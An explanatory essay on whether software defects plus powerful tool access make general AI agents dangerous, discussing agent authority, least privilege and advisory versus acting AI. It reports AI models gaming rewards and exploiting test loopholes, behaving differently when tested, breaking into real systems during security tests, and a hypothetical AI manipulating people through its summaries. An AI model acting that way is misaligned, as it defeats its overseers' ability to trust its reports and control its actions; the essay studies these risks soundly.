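# Software defects and tool access as a source of danger from general AI systems

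## The argument and the terms it uses

A general AI system can perform many kinds of tasks, whereas a chess program or a spam filter performs only one. The best known are large language models, which most people first used as chatbots. Developers increasingly connect these systems to databases, payment systems, code repositories and machines, so the systems can take actions as well as write text. Engineers generally accept that complicated software contains mistakes. One argument for AI risk holds that if all these systems have flaws and they have powerful tools, some of them will do serious harm that nobody intended.

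### A bookings agent

Suppose a small hotel hands its bookings to an AI system. The system reads guests' emails, checks the calendar, takes and cancels reservations, charges cards and pays refunds.

The hotel's system is built around a model, a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model could draft a reply to a guest but could not read or change the calendar. For that it needs a tool, a function it can call to read or change something outside itself. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, such as which rooms are free on Friday; reasoning tools analyse data, for example to find the cheapest rate for five nights; and action tools change something, for example by cancelling a reservation or refunding a card. Stein collected 177,436 public tools that follow the Model Context Protocol,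 the main open standard for connecting models to outside services. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total tool use. Stein estimated use from downloads, so agents may have called the tools more or less often than these figures suggest.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It selects a step, calls a tool, takes in the result and selects the next step, until the task is finished or it needs a human. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that handles the expenses from a business trip. The agent transcribes the photographed receipts, sorts the expenses and submits them through the employer's system. Without tools, it could read a receipt but not file it.

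The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It passes the model its instructions, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) notes that software testers used the term long before language models existed. It defines a harness as software that has a loop, an interface to tools, a way to manage what text the model sees at each step, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. In the hotel, code that holds every refund above £200 until the manager clicks "approve" would meet the last condition. An instruction asking the model to avoid large refunds would not, because the model can fail to follow it.

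An agent's authority is everything it can technically do with the tools and credentials within its reach, whether or not anyone intended it. The hotel's owner may have intended the agent to change one reservation at a time, but if the password in the harness opens the whole reservations database, the agent's authority includes deleting every reservation. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the rules about which actions an agent may take without asking as a separate layer from the boundary that physically confines it, because either can fail while the other holds.

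A defect is a flaw in a model, its training, its harness or its configuration that can lead to wrong behaviour. Suppose an instruction in the harness makes the model read dates month first, while the guests write the day first. A stay on 25/4 causes no problem because there is no twenty-fifth month, so the defect can go unnoticed for weeks. Then a guest asks to cancel "3/4", meaning 3 April, and the agent cancels a stay on 4 March. This is a failure, an occasion when the system does something its developer or user did not want.

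Misalignment is a lasting tendency of a model to pursue ends its developers or users did not intend. If the developer had rewarded the model during training for keeping rooms full, the model might stall guests who want to cancel, week after week and regardless of the date format. A single wrong cancellation would be poor evidence of misalignment compared with a pattern across hundreds of guests.

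### The premises and the gap between them

With these terms the argument takes four lines.

1. General AI systems need powerful tools to be useful.
2. Software as complex as these systems is never free of defects.
3. Some defects lead to harmful use of the tools.
4. Therefore some share of the systems is dangerous.

People dispute the first premise, since plenty of useful work needs only tools that read. The second premise has good support for current systems, wherever in them the defects lie. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that even developers often cannot anticipate specific ways in which their models will fail, or show that such failures will not occur. For the third premise, Stein cites commercially deployed agents whose mistakes deleted live databases and exposed hundreds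 of thousands of patient records.

The step from the third line to the fourth needs support, because the third line concerns kinds of defect and the fourth concerns systems in service. A given hotel agent may have a hundred defects, none of which ever reaches an action tool, or the harness may stop the one that does. The step is stronger when many systems are in service. If each of N systems has an independent probability p of containing a defect that will do harm, the chance that at least one system contains such a defect is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a thousand and N is 10,000, that chance exceeds 99.99%.

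The premises support the claim that some failures will happen. But the same calculation shows that some lifts and kettles will fail, and nobody considers those a threat to civilisation. Without numbers, the argument doesn't establish how many failures there will be or how bad they will get. The assumption that systems fail independently is also doubtful, because many agents run on the same few models, and Stein points out that a fault in a widely used model reaches every agent that depends on it. The share of systems that are dangerous could therefore stay near zero for a long time, then rise to nearly all of them after one bad update.

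Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, present the published argument closest to this one and raise the same objection to it. In their version, humans have so far developed technology largely by understanding how it works, but developers make AI systems by starting with random ones and modifying them repeatedly until the behaviour looks right, so nobody understands the mechanisms inside. Such systems are more likely to have undesired consequences, which may be catastrophic if the systems are powerful. Grace and colleagues object that this is a reason to think the risks are unusually high for a technology, but not that the risk to humanity as a whole is more than negligible, because the steps don't establish how large the effect is. They also doubt that building technology without understanding it is so rare, and give drug development as a counterexample.

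### Expected harm

The missing numbers go into a simple piece of bookkeeping:

expected harm = number of opportunities × probability of a harmful failure × mean severity

The probability has to be per opportunity, whether opportunities are counted as tool calls, runs or whole systems. For example, if 100,000 agents each make 1,000 tool calls a day, they make 100 million calls in total. If one call in 100,000 ends in a harmful error, the agents cause 1,000 harmful errors a day.

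An individual hotel owner, by contrast, would see their agent go wrong about once in a hundred days and could fairly call it reliable. Both descriptions are correct, and much disagreement about whether agents are "safe enough" comes from people looking at only one of them.

Expected harm then depends mostly on severity. If the average harmful error costs £20, the daily total is £20,000, or 20 pence per agent, which almost any business would pay. Now suppose one harmful error in a million costs £10 billion. That adds £10,000 to the mean severity and raises expected harm to about £10 million a day, roughly five hundred times as much. Such an error would occur only about once in a thousand days, so a full year of records would have a roughly 70% chance of containing none. These amounts are invented, but they show how tail risk, the part of expected harm that comes from events too rare to appear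 in ordinary testing, can outweigh all the harm an operator has ever observed. A long record of small failures is good evidence about the £20 errors but almost no evidence about whether a £10 billion error is possible.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides real figures to compare with the example. It sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. At the 0.8% rate, the imagined 100 million daily calls would include 800,000 irreversible actions. If errors were spread evenly over all calls, about eight of the thousand harmful errors a day would be irreversible, but they may well not be spread evenly.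 The sample also covers only one provider, and Claude itself classified the calls. More importantly, the study measured what agents do and how closely people watch them, but not the probability of a harmful failure, which is the middle term of the formula.

### Where the argument comes from

In March 2015, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued that the biggest risk in high-stakes uses of AI is that the algorithms may not always work. Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, reports his view that self-driving cars, rescue robots and weapons will depend on "enormously complex algorithms". Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research on AI safety, and Dietterich thought the many newspaper stories about machines turning on humanity were closer to science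 fiction. He wanted engineers to build systems that stay safe even when their AI components make errors.

In October 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) named five classes of near-term risk in *Rise of Concerns about AI* and put bugs first. A shorter list that Wladawsky-Berger (2015) had quoted in April also began with the complexity of AI software. Dietterich and Horvitz dealt with tool access separately, in their discussion of loss of control. They imagined an autonomous system with access to weapons, large parts of the financial markets or devices that synthesise biologically active molecules, and remarked that it "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". They were less pessimistic than some later writers about whether software could be made reliable. Engineers test and validate the software in autopilots and spacecraft to a very high standard, and Dietterich and Horvitz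 wanted similar practices for AI, though they conceded that systems which learn from data make this harder.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, applied this concern to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match humans across almost all mental tasks. They wrote of security risks "arising from accidents and defects" and expected the first human-level AGI to be an experimental system with some bugs. This would make testing awkward, because the tests that show whether a system is safe to test might themselves be unsafe. They recommended least privilege, the security rule that a program gets only the authority its present task needs. They also gave an early form of the first premise, noting that confining an AGI to answering a few multiple-choice questions would severely hamper its usefulness.

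The shortest version of the argument is a syllogism in The Roots of Progress' *Four lenses on AI risks*: AI is software, all software has bugs, therefore AI will have bugs. The essay adds that programs have more bugs when they are more complex or less well understood, and that some bugs are found only once the program is in use. This argument is hard to fault, but it shows only that defects will exist. The essay's own concern is the narrower case of AI in control of vehicles, factories and power plants.

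### Hostile goals, misuse and plain defects

Better-known arguments for AI risk locate the danger in AI systems' competence or in what people could do with AI's help, rather than in software defects. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, open their list with "competent non-aligned agents". In this argument, humans will build systems that pursue goals autonomously, and may lose out to them as they already lose at games. Another entry is that AI may speed up the development of harmful technologies and put them in more hands. Grace and Young list the black-box argument separately from both. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish malicious use from malfunctions. Under that distinction, the muddled date is a malfunction, but a thief who hides instructions in an email so that the hotel's agent pays a false refund is engaged in malicious use, even if a defect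 in the agent lets the trick work.

Defects can also make an AI system less dangerous. In the discussion under *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the post's author argues that an early AGI's flaws would spoil any attempt to subjugate humanity, because such a plan has many steps, depends on unpredictable people, and requires running a secret global conspiracy, for which there is no training data. Commenters answered that developers keep fixing their products, so the first version that works well enough to accomplish much may also work well enough to be a threat, and that a capable system could avoid the steps it was likely to bungle. Both sides are speculating, but the exchange shows a limit of the argument that defects make AI dangerous. Defects are a real obstacle to a plan with fifty steps but hardly hinder an agent from deleting a database, which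 takes one call. Defects alone are therefore a strong reason to expect harms that take only a step or two, within the authority the agent already has. They could lead to catastrophe in the same way only if somebody had connected the agent to something where a step or two is enough to cause one.

A defect is hard to distinguish from a hostile goal when the flaw lies in training. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The report's glossary calls this goal misgeneralisation, "a training failure" in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but wrongly applies it to new cases. A related fault is rewarding an imperfect proxy for what one wants, as the hotel's developer did by rewarding full rooms. Both faults are defects in the ordinary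 sense, and they result in misalignment. Stein groups mistakes with misalignment, arguing that the available tools determine whether either becomes a harmful act.

The date error and misalignment differ, however, in how well testing can measure their probability of causing failures. The date error affects guests who write ambiguous dates, and it occurs as often in testing as in service if testers write dates the way guests do. A misaligned model's failures all tend in the same direction, and Bengio and colleagues warn that such a model might give false information or conceal undesirable actions. A harmful failure could then be less likely under observation than in use. In that case, even a rate that testers measured honestly would be the wrong number to put into the formula.

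## Whether AI systems need powerful tools to be useful

The premise that general AI systems need powerful tools to be useful can mean that they need some tools, that they need action tools, or that they need broad, standing authority, which is permanent access to much more than the task requires. The hotel's agent needs a tool to find out which rooms are free and an action tool to cancel a stay. It doesn't obviously need a password that opens the whole reservations database at all hours.

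The harm a defect can do depends on how much the agent's tools allow it to do. If a hotel's agent can cancel only one reservation per call, a defect that makes it confuse dates loses the hotel one guest at a time, not every booking at once. Evidence that people want agents to act therefore supports the argument about frequent small failures, but the argument about catastrophe depends on someone giving agents much more powerful tools.

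### Work that needs no action tools

Plenty of useful work needs no tools. A model on its own can draft a letter, translate a menu or explain a contract that someone pastes into a chat. Stein cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. The study found that tool calling had risen to about 15% of the platform's text by late 2025, so most of the traffic apparently still involved no tools. But when a task depends on current or private facts, a person has to paste them in or a tool has to fetch them.

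Fetching facts doesn't require action tools either. Servers are small programs that package tools for agents, and only 11,174 of the 19,388 in Stein's collection offer action tools. The other 42% can read and analyse but can't change anything. Their developers evidently expected someone to find that useful, and people in AI safety have long debated how much such systems could do.

### AI that only gives advice

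In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that even very advanced AI could advise people instead of acting. He criticised the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting this option. He called it "tool AI", by which he meant an AI that people use as an instrument. "Advisory AI" is a less confusing name, because "tool" can also mean a function that an agent calls.

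Karnofsky's example of advisory software was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. An advisory AI and an agent can both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a data set D. The advisory AI then describes A, its likely results and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries A out. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually keep the calculation and leave out the execution. He argued that practically all existing software could run this way, so advisory AI should be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

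Karnofsky was thinking mainly of AI with harmful goals, but his proposal also applies to defects. If the hotel's system could only recommend cancellations, it would still misread "3/4", but the manager would see the recommendation to cancel a stay on 4 March next to the guest's email and could catch the mistake.

One objection was that a good adviser has to collect data, which is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the system could treat its data as fixed, recommend further collection, and perhaps take a few simple actions that its programmers had judged safe in advance. He said developers could later drop particular human checks, one domain at a time, once experience had shown that the checked steps worked.

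Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, objected that the danger would shift to the summary that people read. He imagined a superintelligent AI whose best plan might be to run a certain algorithm, fund a certain laboratory and email a certain politician. Nobody could tell where those steps would lead, so people would have to trust the AI's summary of them. If the designers defined a good summary as one that people in the future would agree with, the AI could recommend a plan that ends with rewiring people's minds so that they agree with the summary. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, gave a less exotic example, in which an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer and scientists might be unable to verify even that the protein would fold into the promised shape.

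Armstrong conceded that an AI that only gives advice is safer in one way. If its plan consisted of killing people one after another, the humans carrying it out would stop after the first deaths, while an agent would carry on. But a plan that people abandon halfway is a poor way to achieve any goal, so he expected the AI to prefer plans that nobody would want to stop until it was too late. Commenters answered that he had assumed a much more powerful and opaque system than Karnofsky had in mind. They also argued that an AI that merely reports the plans that score highest on P has no reason to word its report to increase P.

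This disagreement depends on whether people can understand what the AI recommends. They can understand a £40 refund, so Armstrong's objection is weak in the hotel's case, but it is much stronger for a superintelligence that redesigns the economy. For ordinary defects, a more serious problem with advice is that people may stop reading it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. That figure could reflect careless clicking or sensible requests.

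Armstrong later added a second argument, in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). When someone asks an advisory AI for the best way to reach a goal, the AI itself is an exceptionally powerful resource they could use. For almost any goal, then, the best plan might be to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it. A commenter objected that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask the way to Tunbridge Wells, and that a system told to do a finite task and stop would have no reason to create an agent that goes on forever. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits what the AI does, but not what the plan contains. Even so, a person would have to carry the plan out. People later started building agents without an AI recommending it.

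### The economic case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gave the best-known explanation of why AI systems would need powerful tools to be useful. Gwern argues that a person who must approve each step becomes the bottleneck. The argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can never make the process more than 1/h times as fast. Suppose the hotel's system takes 10 seconds to draft a cancellation and the manager takes 50 seconds to check it. Drafting instantly would make the process only 1.2 times as fast, but removing the manager would make it six times as fast. So the faster the AI becomes, the more the owner gains by removing the person.

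People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with a computer's help, players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, Gwern writes, wins increasingly came from exploiting the human players' mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. Gwern adds that customers mostly want a result and regard advice as a substitute for it, just as they would rather be at their destination than have excellent directions to it.

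Gwern also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent. An AI that can choose which data to study, run experiments or try out its own moves learns more than one that passively receives examples. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that agents are never worse than advisers. An agent can choose only to communicate, so it can match any adviser where action is useless and beat it where action helps.

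Neither point shows that AI systems need powerful tools. An agent that plays Go against itself or chooses its training examples is acting in a broad sense, but it doesn't need access to a bank account. Gwern also acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. A defect often consists of acting when the agent shouldn't, as when the hotel's agent cancels a stay that it should have asked about. The economic argument is stronger, though Gwern allows that forces such as regulation and the fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together work against it. These could slow the adoption of agents, but the commercial pressure would remain.

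Yudkowsky disputed Karnofsky's claim about existing software, arguing that most programs act without asking anyone. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without requesting permission, and factory robots carry out movements themselves instead of suggesting them to a person. People tend to notice the few programs that consult them and overlook the rest. These examples show a demand for software that acts, but each program acts within very narrow limits, so the software that controls a fuel mixture can make adjustments many times a minute but can't send an email.

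Commenters on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post that reprinted his proposal for discussion, predicted that advisory AI wouldn't stay advisory. One pointed out that anybody who could build an advisory AGI could also build an agent, and that people already wanted agents, such as robots to clean the living room. By 2023 this looked right. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing systems like chatbots eleven years early, but judged that Gwern's prediction was winning because companies were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, likewise says that AI companies build agents because their users want them.

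### Powerful AI with limited autonomy

Some later writers tried to keep most of the benefits of agents without building one system that can do everything. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, noted that studies of superintelligence usually picture a single mind pursuing a goal, and proposed treating general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services instead. Gwern summarises his view as a prediction that AI for narrow domains will win economically, despite the advantages of systems that can act. For example, a hotel could use one service to translate emails and another to handle refunds, and the translator would not need the card details. However, one general agent may be more convenient to buy and set up than a dozen services.

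Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, is less optimistic about what the market will choose. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants developers to build systems that lack at least one of the three. An autonomous system could be narrow, for example, and a very intelligent, general one could work under constant human supervision. Aguirre largely accepts Gwern's objection that companies will build the full combination if it is worth more. He describes companies and countries racing towards AGI, so he proposes legal limits on computing power and strict liability for developers who combine all three properties, while protecting those who build more limited systems from that liability.

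His proposal is meant to prevent loss of control, and it would leave many defects unfixed. For example, a narrow, autonomous refunds agent of modest intelligence fits his definition of acceptable AI, but it could still refund the wrong guest or all guests.

Both proposals assume that people can choose how independently an AI works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defends that assumption, arguing that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, because a developer can decide how far the same model in the same setting goes before it consults someone. If so, whether the premise about powerful tools holds depends partly on what developers and users choose, not only on what models can do, and there is now some evidence about those choices.

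### The tools people install

Stein's census of tools is the largest source. Stein sorted tools into perception, reasoning and action, and also into narrow and general. Narrow tools work in a constrained environment, such as one company's service, while general tools reach open-ended environments, such as the web or a whole computer. The table shows examples of narrow and general tools, with each type's share of published tools and of downloads over the whole study period.

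| Type of tool | Narrow example | General example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Search one company's tickets | Search the internet | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Work through biomedical questions | Check any website for accessibility | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency | Operate a computer by mouse clicks | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Developers published more perception tools than action tools, but people downloaded action tools about twice as often. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%, mainly because of general tools that control a browser or a computer. Among servers published by registered companies, which are less likely to be hobby projects, the share rose more, from 21% to 71%. These figures are strong evidence of demand for agents that act, at least among the people who install these tools.

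The 65% is better evidence of what agents are able to do than of what they spend their time doing. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download records, which count installations rather than calls. The records also omit tools that companies host remotely or keep private. And each installation counts as one use of every tool on the server. If a hotel server has two tools for reading the calendar and four for changing it, an owner who installs it just to check for free rooms adds four "uses" of action tools. Browser tools probably inflate the count too, because someone who wants only to read web pages also installs the tools for clicking and typing.

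Software development accounts for 67% of the published tools and 90% of server downloads. On Smithery, a registry that records some actual use, software development's share was closer to 80%, which suggests that programmers are overrepresented in the download data. Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. The main exception is finance, where the number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

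General tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, which counts against a future of purely narrow services. This trend is less certain than the one for action tools, because an AI model classified the tools and human experts agreed with 81% of its labels for perception, reasoning and action, but only 72% of its labels for narrow and general. If the trend is real, it matters a good deal for defects, because 94% of the downloads of general servers included the ability to change things in the open-ended surroundings where those servers operate.

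### How much users let agents do alone

Anthropic's study of its customers' agents reflects actual use more closely because it sampled tool calls instead of installations. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, so most of what customers wanted from these agents involved steps that someone could undo. But Anthropic had to judge each call in isolation, so the figure wouldn't reflect a series of edits that are harmless individually but together ruin a set of accounts.

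About 80% of the calls came from agents with an apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, so people evidently find agents useful with limits on them. The 73% figure for calls with a human involved is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Humans were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Gwern's bottleneck may partly explain this drop, since approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

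Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops). Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking every action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. Some of the change may be people adjusting the default settings to their taste, and experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

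Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These expert users got more out of the agent while supervising it less, but the models and the staff's skill may both have improved in those months, so the figures don't show that reduced supervision caused the higher success rate. Anthropic points out that programming is a favourable case because people can test code before they release it. A legal opinion, by contrast, may take as much expertise to check as to write.

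Users who turn on automatic approval have decided that they don't want to be asked each time. That is evidence that they want the agent to have autonomy, but it is little evidence of how much authority the agent needs, meaning how much it must be able to reach. An agent that works unattended for an hour on a copy of one folder has a lot of autonomy and very little authority. An assistant that holds the administrator's password but asks before every step has a lot of authority and very little autonomy.

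### Broad, standing authority

The best argument for giving a general agent broad authority is that its needs change from one task to the next. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs two read-only tools. Its next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern a different project. An owner who grants exactly the right access for the first task will have to change it for the second. Some of this friction appears in Anthropic's data, where about 12% of the stops Claude Code made of its own accord were to request missing credentials or access.

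Owners often avoid the trouble by granting everything at once. In the same example, an older type of GitHub password gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project the user can open. The assistant might well use much of this access over a month, but to summarize open issues it needs only about two of the tools and one project. A general agent's changing needs are therefore a much better reason to vary its authority over time than to leave all of it switched on.

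Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *MAP*, a study of 254 public servers that let agents use databases. They compared the access requested in each server's setup instructions with the operations in its code, using three levels: reading data, changing data, and administering the database, which includes deleting whole tables. For 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions requested a higher level than the code used. Forty-seven servers requested complete control, but 31 of those did nothing beyond reading and adding records. One server's instructions recommended the most powerful type of account to read three tables that describe the database's contents.

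The count may overstate the excess for some servers, because they pass on whatever command the model writes, and such commands don't appear in the source code. Setup instructions also show only what developers request, and a careful owner may grant less. But Ma and colleagues also built a program that holds each working server to the level of authority its role requires. On 123 servers, median throughput fell by 13.6% but legitimate operations continued as before, so those servers didn't need the extra authority to do their work.

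People were giving software more access than it needed long before AI agents existed, because limiting access takes work and granting too much rarely causes trouble right away. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's analysis of cloud computing accounts, which used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% had more access than they needed. AI agents add to the problem because the model chooses which tool to use. In a test with 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool more than 30% of the time when a weaker one would have done the job. Agents may therefore use excess access even when a task doesn't require it.

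Commercial agents already do useful work under tighter rules. In a survey that Stein cites of people who deploy agents, 68% limited them closely, typically to ten steps or fewer before a human intervened. Cursor, which makes software for writing code with AI, uses a second AI model to review any agent action that its fixed rules and sandboxes don't already cover. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and the agent can often respond by choosing a narrower action. Only about 7% of conversations in this mode include an interruption for the user. These figures come from Cursor itself and measure convenience, not how many harmful actions get through, but they suggest that an agent can be blocked occasionally and still be worth paying for. Narrow permissions take effort to set up and cause delays, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and systems and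 five commercial agents, finds that the commercial agents still tend to offer users only two options, constant permission requests or another AI's judgement.

The evidence that agents don't need broad authority is weakest for those that operate a browser or a whole computer. Access to databases and code projects can be divided into classes such as reading and writing, so Ma and colleagues could measure excess authority. Mouse clicks can't be divided this way, because the same click can archive an email or empty an account. Stein notes that a browser tool can download a necessary file or a piece of malware. If the hotel's agent works through the manager's own browser, it can reach nearly everything the manager can, and restricting the agent without breaking it is hard. The download figures suggest that this kind of tool is becoming more common.

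There is thus clear demand for agents that act, but no established need for unrestricted authority. A defect can do damage through unneeded authority just as easily as through needed authority, so the argument about danger requires only that owners grant too much. Evidence from databases and cloud accounts suggests that they usually do. Whether agents need the authority affects how much must be given up to reduce the danger. If they needed the master password, making them safer would make them much less useful, whereas making the 123 database servers safer reduced their speed by about an eighth.

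## Where defects enter an AI system

An agent with too much authority causes no trouble as long as it works correctly. The argument's second premise is that it won't always work correctly, because software this complex always has defects. The hotel's agent combines code that somebody wrote and can read with a trained model that nobody wrote line by line. Defects in either part can be hard to find, but those in the code are usually easy to fix. Those in the model can also be hard to explain and hard to fix without changing something else.

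The table goes through the hotel's agent from the inside out, with an invented defect for each layer.

| Layer | Possible defect | How someone might find it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and reward | The developer rewarded the model for keeping rooms full | Read a sample of training tasks and the answers that scored well | Change the reward and train again |
| Trained model | The model stalls guests who want to cancel | Compare its behaviour across hundreds of guests | Train it further, with uncertain side effects |
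| Harness | The code that holds large refunds overlooks refunds in euros | Read or test the code | Correct the code |
| Tools | The cancellation tool cancels every stay under the same surname | Test it with two guests called Smith | Correct the tool |
| Configuration | The agent's password opens the whole database | List what each password opens | Issue a narrower password |
| Instructions | The prompt makes the model read dates month first | Try some ambiguous dates | Rewrite the prompt |

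Real failures often involve several layers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that invents a fact, which leads to an incorrect tool call and affects later steps.

### Training data and reward

Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text and then refine it on tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model works in training environments, each with a task, any tools the task requires and a way to score the result. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A defect in training can be a bad example, a task with no solution, or a score that rewards the wrong thing.

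OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* attributes the frequent mentions of goblins by the company's models to a misplaced reward. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors involving creatures. Mentions of goblins rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its responses therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as responses in other modes. The remaining third of mentions appeared in those other modes because a feedback loop in training had spread the habit.

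OpenAI contrasts the model's habit of mentioning goblins with ordinary model bugs, which appear as a sudden shift in a test score or training metric and can be traced to a specific change. The mentions of goblins increased gradually, and any single one looked harmless. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added a line to the standing instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, telling the model not to mention goblins. Adding this instruction was easier than removing the habit.

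Rewards can go wrong in more serious ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and had learned to score well on an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic changed the environments and returned to a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits.

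By that spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for problems that included rewards the model could cheat, broken tasks and misconfiguration. The flagged environments were reinstated once they were fixed. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The 10% figure comes from one company and covers both mild and serious faults, but it suggests that defects in training environments are common even where people are looking for them.

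### The trained model

A programmer can write down what a refund function should do with any amount of money and then check that it does so. A model that answers guests' emails has no such complete specification, because nobody can write down the right reply to every email a guest might send. There is also no line of code to inspect for a defect such as stalling guests who want to cancel. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and no single number encodes that defect. The same numbers contribute to many behaviours, so further training to correct one can change others.

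Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Mythos 5, one of the models that broke into real companies' systems during misconfigured security tests. The model tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on with its task. Anthropic searched its training data and its models back to the Claude 4 series for the cause and found no single root cause. The habit appeared in training runs but didn't become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more training environments designed to teach good conduct reduced the habit anyway. But as with a software bug that disappears before anyone finds its cause, there is little reason to be sure that the problem is fixed.

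Further training can also do more good than expected. Anthropic trained a model on a small set of chats in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas, and this reduced the rate of harmful behaviour in Anthropic's tests of agents to zero. The effect carried over from giving advice to taking actions.

However, finding no failures in tests is weaker evidence of reliability for a model than for a refund function. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5's misbehaviour could be so severe, partly because the company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

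### How a narrow flaw spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a flaw in one small area of training can affect a model's behaviour on a wide range of unrelated topics. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole and no warning. When the researchers asked the model about other things, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although its new training had contained only code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

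*Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the effect did not appear in comparison models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Insecure code alone therefore didn't explain the effect. It seemed to matter that the assistant was quietly harming someone who had asked for help.

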